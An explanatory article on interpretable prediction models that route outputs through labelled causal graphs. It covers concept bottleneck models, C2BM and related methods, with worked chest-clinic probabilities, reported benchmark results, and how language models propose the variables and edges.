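# Causal graphs with natural-language labels as an interpretable bottleneck for model predictions

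## What it means to route a prediction through a labelled causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, or edges, where an edge from A to B means that A directly influences B. When the variables have names in ordinary language, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", a person can read the diagram and dispute it. Some AI systems use such a graph as a stage in their computation. The system takes in an X-ray or a patient's notes, works out a value for each named variable, and uses the edges to derive its prediction from those values. Researchers build systems this way so that a doctor or an engineer can inspect the steps and change one that is wrong.

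An ordinary neural network has no such steps. A network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray turns pixels into a grade through millions of numerical operations, and the intermediate numbers have no names that a radiologist would recognise. She can accept or reject the grade, but she can't easily tell whether it is based on a narrowed joint space or a smudge on the film.

### Concept bottleneck models

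Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older remedy: make the network predict a short list of human-chosen quantities first, then predict the outcome from those quantities alone. The literature calls the quantities concepts. They are variables in the ordinary statistical sense, the word or phrase that names one is its label, and the outcome is the target. With X for the input, V for the variables and Y for the target, the model has the form

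P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) P(V | X)

The factor P(V | X) is the part of the model that assigns values to the variables based on the input. P(Y | V) turns those values into a prediction. X does not appear in P(Y | V), so the X-ray can affect the grade only through the variables, which makes them a bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues wanted a model that a specialist could question and correct. A radiologist might ask whether the model would still grade a knee as severe without the bone spur. If she sees that the spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value and the model recomputes the grade. They tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical variables, and on 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, replacing two predicted variables with their true values cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of grades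 from 0 to 3. The true values came from the data set's annotations, so the experiment simulated a radiologist whose corrections are as accurate as those annotations.

One alternative is to train the network as usual and search it for the variables afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple models that estimate a variable from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the clinical variables with an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe would not show whether the network's answer depends on the variable.

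Variables built into a model may not mean what their labels suggest. In one version, the training put heavy weight on the final grade and little on the variables. Replacing that model's values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. The "bone spur" value had diverged from the true one, and the second half of the model had adapted to the difference.

These models are also flat, meaning that every variable feeds the target directly and no variable feeds another. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that this misleads readers. If "cough" and "smoker" both feed a prediction of lung cancer, a reader may conclude that less coughing would lower the risk. They propose a graph bottleneck instead, in which a causal graph links the variables and the model computes each variable from its parents, the variables with edges into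 it.

Koh and colleagues had foreseen part of the objection and did not think it fatal. They noted that swelling does not cause arthritis but predicts it well, and that a model that uses swelling will be more accurate once someone corrects a wrong value for it. They meant an intervention on a value inside the model, "not on that concept in reality".

### A worked example: the chest clinic

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, illustrated a method of calculation with a small invented network about patients at a chest clinic. The network is called Asia because one of its eight yes-or-no variables is a recent visit to Asia, which raises the chance of tuberculosis. Without the tuberculosis branch and the X-ray result, four variables remain. Smoking leads to bronchitis and to lung cancer, and both diseases lead to breathlessness.

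Each variable V_i has a structural equation, V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i), which gives its value from its parents PA_i and a noise term U_i. The noise term stands for everything the graph leaves out. For bronchitis, the noise term could be a random number between 0 and 1, and the equation could give a smoker bronchitis if the number is below 0.6 and a non-smoker if it is below 0.3. The graph must have no cycles, meaning that no path of edges leads back to where it began, so the equations can run in order from causes to effects.

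Højsgaard, in *Graphical Independence Networks*, a guide to a statistics package, reproduces the 1988 probabilities. Half the patients smoke. The chance of lung cancer is 0.1 for a smoker and 0.01 for a non-smoker. Breathlessness depends on the two diseases:

| Bronchitis | Lung cancer | Chance of breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 0.7 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

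For a smoker with bronchitis, the chance of breathlessness averages over the possibility of cancer:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81

For a smoker without bronchitis:

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

Six smokers in ten have bronchitis, so for smokers in general:

0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.55

A university handout on the same network, *Example for bucket elimination algorithm*, has the same 0.81 and 0.16 among its intermediate results. Adding the missing tuberculosis branch changes 0.55 only to 0.553, because about one patient in a hundred has the disease.

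Now suppose that a treatment removes the bronchitis. This is an intervention, written do(bronchitis = absent), which sets a variable to a value from outside. To calculate its effect, we replace the structural equation for bronchitis with the constant "absent" and leave every other equation alone. The smoker's chance of breathlessness falls from 0.55 to 0.16. A reader can also see that the remaining risk comes from the path through lung cancer, which is still open, and from the occasional breathlessness that occurs without either disease.

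For a known smoker, learning that bronchitis is absent gives the same 0.16 as making it absent. The two give different results when the patient's smoking status is unknown. Learning that the patient doesn't have bronchitis lowers the probability that they smoke from 0.5 to 0.36, and so lowers the probability of lung cancer from 0.055 to 0.043. Curing bronchitis changes neither probability, because the graph has no edge from bronchitis to smoking or to cancer.

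The same numbers give a version of the cough problem. A flat model could predict lung cancer from "smoker" and "breathless". Fitted perfectly, it gives a breathless smoker a 0.15 chance of cancer and a smoker who isn't breathless a 0.04 chance. If "breathless" was entered by mistake, correcting the entry and reading off 0.04 is right, and this is the use that Koh and colleagues defended. But if the patient is breathless and an inhaler relieves her, her chance of cancer is still 0.15, so the flat model's 0.04 is wrong. The flat model doesn't distinguish correcting a record from treating a patient. In the causal graph, the edge runs from cancer to breathlessness, so a reader can see that relieving the symptom doesn't remove the cancer.

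Edges among the variables also mean that correcting one can update others. Changing "smoker" from no to yes raises the probability of bronchitis from 0.3 to 0.6, of cancer from 0.01 to 0.1 and of breathlessness from 0.31 to 0.55. De Felice and colleagues point out that the variables in most flat bottlenecks are independent of one another, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged.

### Why data alone often cannot orient an edge

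All of this depends on the edges pointing the right way, and patient records may not show the direction. In a graph of only smoking and bronchitis, with the edge running from smoking to bronchitis, half the patients smoke and 60% of smokers have bronchitis, so 30% of all patients are smokers with bronchitis. If the edge is reversed, so that bronchitis causes smoking, 45% of patients have bronchitis and two thirds of those smoke, which again gives 30%. Both graphs reproduce every frequency in the records, however many records there are. Only their predictions about interventions differ. If the reversed edge were correct, curing everybody's bronchitis would cut the share of smokers from 50% to 36%.

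Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same dependences and independences among their variables. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) explains that we cannot tell such graphs apart by observing those patterns. The test for equivalence goes back to Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990). As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the set of edges without their directions. A v-structure is a pair of edges that point into the same variable from two variables with no edge between them.

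The clinic fragment contains one v-structure, in which bronchitis and lung cancer both cause breathlessness. Among smokers, the two diseases are unrelated. Among breathless smokers, the probability of cancer is 0.11 if the patient also has bronchitis and 0.44 if she does not, because bronchitis would already explain the breathlessness. No graph with either edge into breathlessness reversed would produce this full pattern, so data can determine the direction of both edges.

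Data cannot determine the direction of the edges from smoking to bronchitis and lung cancer. The same 2025 paper cites a rule from Chickering that an edge is reversible exactly when the variables it connects have the same parents, leaving aside the edge itself. Smoking has no parents, and bronchitis and lung cancer have none apart from smoking, so either edge can be reversed on its own. Reversing both would create a new v-structure at smoking, which would not fit the data. That leaves three graphs that fit equally well. This is a favourable case because it assumes that no unmeasured factor causes two of the variables at once.

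Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't test these edges. A graph bottleneck with the edge from smoking to bronchitis reversed could predict breathlessness just as well for new patients from the same clinic, and the error would show only when someone used the graph to choose a treatment. The statistician F. P. Kelly made a related point about the original method in *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, observing that the calculations ran on an undirected graph and that the causal network was only a favoured way to specify it.

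Other information, such as the fact that smoking usually comes years before bronchitis, can orient edges that the records leave undirected. This information can come from experiments, medical experts or published papers. De Felice and colleagues use an algorithm to find the equivalence class, then ask a language model to orient the undirected edges. In practice, algorithms can also fail to recover the part of the graph that data should determine in principle. According to the documentation for *asia* in bnlearn, a widely used software package, standard learning algorithms fail to recover the full eight-variable network because one variable, "tuberculosis or lung cancer", follows logically from the two diseases, so its probabilities given them are exactly 0 or 1.

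### Three things a causal graph may depict

Researchers also draw causal graphs of AI models. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a causal graph may represent in work on language models. It may represent the real-world process that produced the data. It may represent a model's high-level reasoning, which includes the named variables the model derives from a text, how these depend on one another and how they lead to the answer. Or it may represent the model's internal components, such as neurons and attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text), with edges for their effects on each other.

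A causal graph can describe a disease correctly but misdescribe the model that makes predictions about it, or the reverse. For example, a network might predict breathlessness from the letterhead on the referral because one hospital sends the sickest patients. The chest-clinic graph shown beside its answer would be medically correct but would not describe how the network made the prediction. Conversely, if a model computes cancer risk from coughing, a graph with an edge from "cough" to "cancer" describes the model correctly but gets the disease wrong.

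Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They had three language models diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from synthetic patient descriptions generated from a known causal graph. The models picked out similar variables, which matched those in the known graph. But the graphs the researchers recovered for the models' reasoning differed from model to model, so they cannot all match the known graph. Some of the difference may come from errors in the recovery, which are hard to rule out because nobody has a true graph of a language model's reasoning to check against.

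A graph bottleneck is a better guide to how a model computes its predictions than a graph recovered after the fact. Its designers impose the graph, so from the named variables onward the edges show which variables the model may use to compute which others. This guarantee does not cover the network that infers the named variables from the input, such as whether a patient is a smoker, and that network is as opaque as any other. Designers can also impose a false graph as easily as a true one, so the guarantee does not make a model what De Felice and colleagues call causally reliable, meaning that the structure of its decisions is consistent with the real mechanisms.

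In the same published discussion, in 1988, the statistician D. J. Hand remarked that the paper contained little about how to construct the network, which he considered the most important part of building such a system. The first assumption on A. R. Thatcher's list of those the method makes was "A causal network exists and is known." Hand also doubted that long chains of causes suit every problem and thought that a broad, shallow network fits many of them better, which is close to a defence of the flat bottleneck for pure diagnosis.

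The chest clinic network was written by hand. In current systems a language model often proposes both the variables and the edges, which raises the question of where its proposals come from and how often they are right. Even a correct graph is of little use if the value labelled "bronchitis" tracks something else, as the value labelled "bone spur" did in the badly weighted knee model. Information can also bypass the labels in two ways. One is leakage, when the predicted values carry more information about the target than the true values would. The other is a side channel, a direct path from input to prediction that some designers add because their list of variables is incomplete. These problems matter most for Scientist AI, a proposal to base the safety of advanced AI on predictions explained through statements in natural language.

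## How models compute and correct a prediction through a causal graph

The chest-clinic calculation used known probabilities and a patient's recorded smoking status. A system that reads X-rays or clinical notes has neither, so it must estimate each variable from the input and learn from data how that variable depends on its parents. De Felice and colleagues built a graph bottleneck that does both, the Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Model (C2BM). Other designs differ mainly in where the graph comes from and what happens when a person corrects a value.

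### From input to prediction in C2BM

C2BM first needs a causal graph, which experts can draw or an automatic procedure can propose. The model keeps only the target and its ancestors, the variables with a directed path to the target. If the target is breathlessness, the model keeps "smoker" and the diseases but drops "X-ray anomalies", because anomalies on an X-ray don't cause breathlessness.

A neural network called the encoder then turns the input into one embedding for each variable. An embedding is a list of numbers without individual labels. It replaces the noise term U_i in the structural equation. That term was a random number in the clinic example, but C2BM computes the embedding from the patient's data.

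The model predicts the variables without parents first, each from its own embedding. Every later variable is a weighted sum of its parents:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j, where j runs over the parents of V_i

In the full Asia network, breathlessness has two parents, "bronchitis" and "tuberculosis or lung cancer". The last step is therefore

breathlessness = σ(θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × tuberculosis or lung cancer)

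where σ converts any sum into a number between 0 and 1.

A second network computes the weights θ separately for each input, based on the embedding of the variable being predicted. Suppose the model gives one patient a value of 0.9 for bronchitis and 0.2 for "tuberculosis or cancer". With weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 2.0 and the chance of breathlessness is 0.88. For another patient with the same two values, the network might compute weights of −1 and 1, giving a sum of −0.7 and a chance of 0.33.

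This design is useful because people can read a weighted sum easily, but few real relationships are straight lines. Choosing new weights for each patient lets the model approximate a curve with short straight segments. However, the weights themselves can then carry information from the input to the prediction.

De Felice and colleagues print one such calculation from their Asia model. The model gives the patient a 0.99 probability of lung cancer but predicts that she isn't breathless. The weight on bronchitis favours a prediction of breathlessness, but the negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs it. In the original network, cancer always makes breathlessness more likely, raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.7 in a patient without bronchitis. The model therefore has the correct edge but gives it the wrong sign for this patient, an error that checking only the edges would not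 reveal.

Training requires the true value of every variable for every example. The training objective puts 80% of its weight on predicting the named variables and 20% on the target, which guards against the drift that Koh and colleagues saw in their badly weighted knee model. The program also replaces a random quarter of the predicted values with the true ones, which trains the later equations to respond to corrections.

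### Accuracy and agreement with the reference graph

De Felice and colleagues tested C2BM on nine data sets. Five came from published Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable: Asia, Sachs (proteins in human cells), Insurance (car insurance risks), Alarm (patient monitoring) and Hailfinder (summer hail in Colorado). The researchers drew 10,000 cases from each network. These networks contain no images, so they made an input for each case by compressing its true values into a list of numbers and mixing that list half and half with random noise. The other four data sets were coloured handwritten digits, celebrity faces, birds, and chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung.

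The comparison included an opaque network with no named variables and three kinds of flat bottleneck: the ordinary concept bottleneck model, the Concept Embedding Model (CEM) and the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM). A CEM represents each variable by an embedding as well as a probability, so that more information reaches the target. An SCBM learns how the variables correlate. The table shows the percentage of targets each model predicted correctly on some of the data sets.

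| Model | Asia | Hailfinder | Faces | Birds | Collapsed lung | Asia with "smoker" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Ordinary bottleneck (linear) | 71.2 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 56.0 |
| CEM | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| SCBM | 70.7 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 78.4 | 61.8 |
| C2BM | 71.4 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 80.5 | 70.8 |

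C2BM stayed within three points of the opaque network on all nine data sets, sometimes above it and sometimes below. On Asia, the models perform almost identically. Under the Asia network's probabilities, a model that knew both parents' true values would predict breathlessness correctly about 85% of the time, so most of the shortfall comes from noise in the input, which affects every model alike. For the last column, the researchers removed every variable except "smoker" and the target. The ordinary bottleneck fell to 56%, while C2BM still reached 70.8%. This is more than smoking status alone can support, because C2BM's weights also depend on the input.

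De Felice and colleagues checked the graphs against the published networks. The language model used after their search algorithm is given retrieved documents and can either orient an undirected edge or delete it. The error count below includes missing edges, extra edges, and edges with the wrong direction or no direction.

| Network | Edges in the reference graph | Errors in a flat graph | Errors after the algorithm | Errors after the language model |
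|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The flat graph is a weak baseline, since nobody proposes it as a description of the world. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The language model helped a great deal on Sachs and hardly at all on the two largest networks.

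For the Sachs network, De Felice and colleagues also report a distance that penalizes each kind of error differently. After the algorithm runs, this distance is 3.4, which equals the penalty for 17 undirected edges, so the algorithm had found every link but no directions. The distance after the language model's changes implies that the model oriented ten edges correctly, reversed one and deleted six that belong in the graph. The model also had unusual help on this network, because the researchers chose the documents it was given and included the paper from which the network comes. Without retrieved documents, the errors rose from 7 to 12.

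Wrong edges had little effect on accuracy, which stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the proposed graph with the reference graph. On Insurance, accuracy was 66.4% with either graph, even though the proposed one had 18 errors. As with the reversed smoking edge in the clinic example, a model can predict well through a partly false graph.

### Learning the graph or compiling it

C2BM fixes its graph before training. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can learn the graph along with the task. If any variable may depend on any other, the predictions can become circular, with smoking predicted from bronchitis and bronchitis from smoking. To avoid this, the model keeps two copies of each variable during training. It estimates the first copy from the input and predicts the second from the first copies of the other variables,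 so no calculation needs its own result.

A table of numbers records how strongly each variable feeds into every other. The starting values depend on how much uncertainty about one variable remains once the other is known, and training then adjusts them. A threshold removes weak links, and a penalty discourages cycles. Once no cycles remain, the two layers of copies unfold into an ordinary graph that runs from causes to effects.

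This procedure does not require a cause in the model to be a cause in the world, as Dominici and colleagues state explicitly. Their learned graph represents the model's reasoning, whereas De Felice and colleagues want theirs to represent the disease as well.

On a set of celebrity faces, the model with a learned graph correctly predicted 78.2% of all variables, including the target, compared with 79.6% for an opaque network and 79.0% for a flat bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 93.3%, compared with 94.9% for the opaque network and 92.2% for the flat bottleneck. A version that used a graph from a separate search algorithm did about as well on the faces, at 78.4%. The researchers couldn't run that algorithm on CIFAR-10 because it needed too much computation.

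In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) instead assume that the graph is supplied. They estimate its probability tables from training data and compile the graph and tables into a circuit of additions and multiplications, like the small one formed by the clinic sums in the previous section. Once built, the circuit computes probabilities and the effects of interventions exactly, in time proportional to its size, although for some graphs it becomes enormous. C2BM, by contrast, approximates the structural equations with neural networks.

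The circuit knows about patients in general and hasn't seen this patient's X-ray. A separate neural network has seen the X-ray but estimates each variable on its own, with no regard for the graph. Chen and Zhao combine the two whenever somebody corrects a value:

P(v | X, correction) ∝ P_network(v | X)^(1−α) × P_circuit(v)^α

The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how closely the result follows the circuit. Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.2 chance of bronchitis, and a doctor then enters that the patient smokes. The circuit gives smokers a 0.6 chance. With α at 0.5 the combined chance is 0.38, and with α at 0.9 it is 0.56. A flat bottleneck would leave the chance at 0.2.

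This rule is an approximation. If the X-ray is evidence only about bronchitis, Bayes' rule gives 0.31, which is lower than both results. Chen and Zhao use the approximation because the exact answer requires knowing how the variables produce the image, and few image models supply usable probabilities for that. They instead choose α on held-out data when the test images resemble the training images, and set it to 0.9 when they don't.

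### Questions posed in text

All of these models need training data in which someone has recorded the variables. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model in place of the data. A user describes a decision, such as whether to build a charging station at a certain site. The language model writes sentences about situations that would favour each outcome, then condenses them into factors with possible values, such as how accessible the site is. It is given only the general scenario at this stage, so that the details of one site can't influence the factors. A filter removes factors that make no difference to the outcome, such as the colour of the vehicle.

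To judge a particular site, the language model checks which factor values the description implies. A formula then combines them. If p_j is the chance of the outcome given factor j alone, and the two outcomes start out equally likely, the combined chance is

P = Π p_j / (Π p_j + Π (1 − p_j))

Two factors that each give a probability of 0.75 combine to 0.90. If the description doesn't mention the second factor, BIRD averages over its possible values. If that factor is equally likely to give 0.25 or 0.75, the result is 0.70, the average of 0.50 and 0.90.

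The values p_j start at 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, depending on whether the language model rates the factor value as supporting the outcome, neutral or opposing it. The program then draws 128 random combinations of factor values and has the language model rate each on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It adjusts the p_j until the formula comes close to those ratings. A person who disagrees with a p_j can set it by hand. This corrects the model's rule for every site with that factor value, whereas correcting the recorded value for a bone spur affects only one patient.

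BIRD is a flat bottleneck, and its formula assumes that the factors are independent given the description. If the factors were "smoker" and "bronchitis", the formula would count the smoking twice.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to conditions that favoured an outcome more strongly. They took 350 pairs of conditions that both favoured the same outcome and asked people which favoured it more, or whether both favoured it equally. The models had to give each condition a probability without seeing the other. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, BIRD with the Llama 3.1 model scored 0.59. The same model reasoning step by step scored 0.31, GPT-4 scored 0.29 and random guessing scored 0.33.

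GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to pick one. So it could often tell which case was stronger, but it had trouble giving consistent numbers in answer to separate questions. Most of BIRD's advantage also came without the fitting, since it already scored 0.57 with every p_j left at its starting value of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. Both language models are several generations old, and current ones may need less help.

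The advantage was smaller in plain decisions between two outcomes. With Llama 3.1, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 points on each of three data sets. With the older Llama 2, it scored higher on one data set and lower on two, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. These comparisons leave out the cases BIRD cannot answer because the description matched none of the factors.

BIRD can also use its list of factors to find the most important one that the description doesn't mention and turn it into a question for the user. In 250 comparisons, people preferred its question 52.8% of the time and the language model's own question 32.8% of the time.

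### A graph fitted to a finished model

A company with a working fraud detector may not want to rebuild it as a bottleneck. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a second model to imitate its scores. The second model predicts named variables, links them through a causal graph and outputs an estimate of the detector's score. Experts or a search algorithm supply the graph, in which the score can't cause any other variable.

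They tried this on the bird photographs and on about 5.5 million transactions at an online retailer, and report that the imitations matched the original scores more closely than other explainers based on named variables did. Because the detector is unchanged, its accuracy can't suffer, but the graph also doesn't constrain its predictions. If an analyst corrects a variable in the imitation, the explanation changes but the transaction's score stays the same.

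A close match in scores also doesn't show that the two models work alike. In one version, the network that sets the edge weights receives the detector's score as an input, so it can help reproduce the score even if the named variables don't account for it. Dominici and colleagues object to such imitations in general because two models can make the same predictions in different ways.

DiConStruct also calculates an attribution for each variable by setting the variable to yes or no and recalculating the score. In Moreira and colleagues' description, the other variables keep their predicted values during this step. In the clinic example, this method would assign "smoker" no influence on breathlessness, because smoking acts only through the two diseases and their values would not change.

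### Correcting a value and asking what would happen

A person can overwrite a value in the bottleneck to correct an error or to explore a hypothetical. A doctor may see that the model misread the notes and that the patient doesn't have bronchitis. Or she may want to know what would happen if treatment cured a patient's bronchitis. Researchers commonly call both changes interventions, but only the second is an intervention in the sense of do(V = v).

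A correction is evidence about the patient, and evidence about an effect bears on its causes. In the clinic, where bronchitis is absent in 40% of smokers and 70% of non-smokers, learning that a patient doesn't have it lowers the chance that she smokes from 0.50 to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.2 / 0.55 = 0.36

Treatment gives no such information, so it leaves the chance at 0.50. The values further along differ too:

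| | Bronchitis found to be absent | Bronchitis set to absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she smokes | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Chance of lung cancer | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Chance of breathlessness | 0.126 | 0.133 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for breathlessness here, because the doctor has settled its main cause under either rule. It matters more for lung cancer, where a model that handled the doctor's correction as a treatment would overstate the chance of cancer by more than a quarter.

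In C2BM, De Felice and colleagues treat replacing a predicted value with the true one as a special case of a do-intervention, and it changes only the variables downstream. Dominici and colleagues use different names for correcting a value and setting it to an arbitrary one, but a correction in their model also changes only the variable's descendants. Chen and Zhao motivate their method by noting that knowing a patient smokes should raise the likelihood of lung cancer. That is a point about evidence, but their circuit computes the effect of an intervention. It could condition on the evidence just as easily, since it also computes ordinary conditional probabilities.

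Among the models compared here, only SCBM treats a correction as evidence about the other variables. It models all the variables with a joint distribution and, when someone corrects one, recalculates the rest given the new value. De Felice and colleagues criticise it for changing variables that are merely correlated with the corrected one. This criticism holds for what-if questions and for cases where a correlation in the training data no longer applies, but not for correcting a misread value in a population like the training data. For example, yellow fingers and lung cancer are correlated because smoking causes both, so a doctor who learns that a patient's fingers are yellow should think cancer more likely. In ordinary flat bottlenecks and BIRD, correcting one variable leaves all the others unchanged.

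The same preference for causes limits which variables the models can use. C2BM discards everything that isn't an ancestor of the target, and Chen and Zhao assume that no variable is an effect of the target. Koh and colleagues defended using swelling to predict arthritis, although swelling is a result of the disease. With a medically correct graph, neither C2BM nor Chen and Zhao's model could use swelling as a named variable. This is a serious restriction in diagnosis, where doctors routinely reason from symptoms to causes.

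### What corrections gained

On the celebrity faces, Dominici and colleagues found that seven corrections raised the accuracy of the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. The flat models came close to that only after the researchers had corrected every variable except the target. De Felice and colleagues found the same pattern for C2BM, which reached higher accuracy with fewer corrections, particularly on the intermediate variables. Corrections to a flat bottleneck can't improve those variables.

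In Chen and Zhao's tests, all the models performed similarly when the test images resembled the training images, with C2BM slightly ahead on faces. The models differed much more when Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down. In one task, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the rotation cut the share of digits it identified correctly from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, Chen and Zhao's model beat the next best by 23% on the sums. On upside-down faces, it led by 24% after two corrections.

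Those margins depend on how the tests were set up. In the addition task, the researchers made the second digit one more than the first in 80% of cases, so the rule and the first digit were usually enough to predict the second without its image. With upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α increased towards 1, so predictions were best when they used only the correction and the graph. On normal images the best α was 0.3. The experiment shows that a correct graph with strong dependences is valuable when the encoder fails, but it provides little evidence about graphs with weak dependences or wrong edges.

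These gains also don't show that treating corrections as interventions is the better rule. Chen and Zhao corrected the variables in order of depth, starting with those that have no parents. By the time they reached an effect, they had already corrected all its causes, so no belief about a cause remained to update, and the two rules give the circuit identical answers at every step. De Felice and colleagues also worked from the top of the graph down. A doctor who corrects errors as she notices them will often correct a symptom before its causes, and the two rules can then give different answers.

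C2BM had a harder test on the coloured digits, where the target was whether a digit is odd or even. Every odd digit and no even digit was green in the training images, and the colours were reversed in the test images. The search algorithm proposed an edge between colour and parity, and the language model removed it.

C2BM's first predictions still failed, as did those of the other models, because all their encoders had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the true digit, C2BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, well above the others, because its graph lets parity depend on the number and not on the colour. In the flat models, colour still fed directly into the target. The graph made the error correctable, but a person had to notice it and enter the right digit.

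### What-if questions

Cutting a variable off from its causes is the right rule for a what-if question. De Felice and colleagues used it to examine bias in an invented hiring decision based on the celebrity faces. A film role requires a pointy nose, but the hiring manager also wants someone "qualified", which in practice means attractive or heavily made up. In the graph, attractiveness affects hiring only through "qualified", so if someone sets "qualified" directly, attractiveness should no longer affect hiring.

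They measured how much the model's hiring prediction changed when they switched "attractive" from no to yes. Once they fixed "qualified", the effect fell to exactly zero in C2BM and from 30.9% to 14.8% in SCBM, but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in the linear flat bottleneck. The flat models did not remove the effect because each variable has its own connection to the target, so fixing "qualified" leaves the connection from "attractive" in place. Dominici and colleagues ran a similar test on four data sets. Blocking the path removed the whole effect in their model, while the ordinary bottleneck kept about 98% of it on the face data set.

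The zeros follow from the design, since a variable can't affect the target when every path between them is blocked. They confirm that the software follows the graph. In C2BM, blocking the paths removes the effect of the variable "attractive" but not that of the face in the photograph, which still helps set the weights.

Answers to what-if questions also reflect the relationships in the graph, whether or not they hold in the world. Dominici and colleagues asked their model what would change if a person in one of the photographs wore lipstick, and the model switched "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to yes as well. This result describes the model, since in reality a person can put on lipstick without putting on other makeup.

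## How language models propose the variables and the edges

Before training a graph bottleneck, someone has to choose the variables, record their values for every training example and draw the edges. Specialists can do all three, but their time is expensive, and few data sets already include these values. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models for these tasks.

### Asking for a list of variables

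In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built bottlenecks for image recognition without hand-recorded values for the variables, which is what "label-free" means. For each class, such as a species of bird, they asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers.

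The pooled list is long and messy, so a program filters it. It deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too close in meaning to a class name. Without the class-name filter, the model could classify a bird as a sparrow and give "looks like a sparrow" as the reason. The program also deletes phrases that don't match any of the training images well.

The researchers used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, to measure how well a phrase matches an image. CLIP turns the image and the phrase into two lists of numbers, and multiplying the lists together gives a score for the match. These scores replace human annotations. The researchers trained a new layer on top of an existing image network so that, for example, the value for "yellow legs" is high in images where that phrase has a high CLIP score. They dropped any variable that the layer couldn't learn. A weighted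 sum of the remaining variables then predicts the class. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, there were 4,505 variables. The bottleneck classified 72% of the test images correctly, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had taken a similar route a few months earlier with a method called LaBo. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, a second model split them into short phrases, and a program deleted the class names. LaBo then selects a fixed number of phrases for each class using two scores. The coverage score is higher when the selected phrases represent the whole range of candidates, which discourages picking five ways of saying "brown wings". The discriminability score favours phrases that fit few classes:

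D(c) = Σ_y s(y|c) log s(y|c)

Here s(y|c) is the share of phrase c's total similarity that goes to images of class y. With four classes, a phrase that fits all of them equally has four shares of 0.25 and scores −1.39. A phrase with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.94, so LaBo ranks it higher.

LaBo also uses GPT-3's associations between phrases and classes as starting weights for the final prediction. This helps most when data are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63% accuracy across 11 data sets, compared with 52% for a model trained directly on CLIP's numbers. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 86% and the other model 87%.

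The language model can fail by proposing a bad variable or by omitting a good one. Yang and colleagues had to adjust their prompt because GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise. The filters remove some bad proposals, but they can't add a variable the model omitted.

Researchers still use this procedure with few changes. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps two of the three prompts and the 30-character limit but replaces GPT-3 with GPT-4. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats the whole procedure five times on one data set to see how far the lists agree. De Felice and colleagues used a version of it for C2BM's test on collapsed lungs because the X-rays came with no recorded variables. GPT-4o proposed the variables and a medical version of CLIP supplied their values, so the "true" values used in training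 were a model's estimates.

### Asking again about the unexplained cases

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses omitted variables with a method called COAT, which checks what the first variables don't explain and then prompts a language model for more. In one example, the data are written reviews of apples, each with a rating. COAT gives the language model a few reviews grouped by rating and prompts it for variables that distinguish the groups, each with a rule for assigning its values. For sweetness, a review gets 1 if the customer liked the sweetness, −1 if the sweetness disappointed them, and 0 if the review doesn't mention it. A second language model applies the rules to every review.

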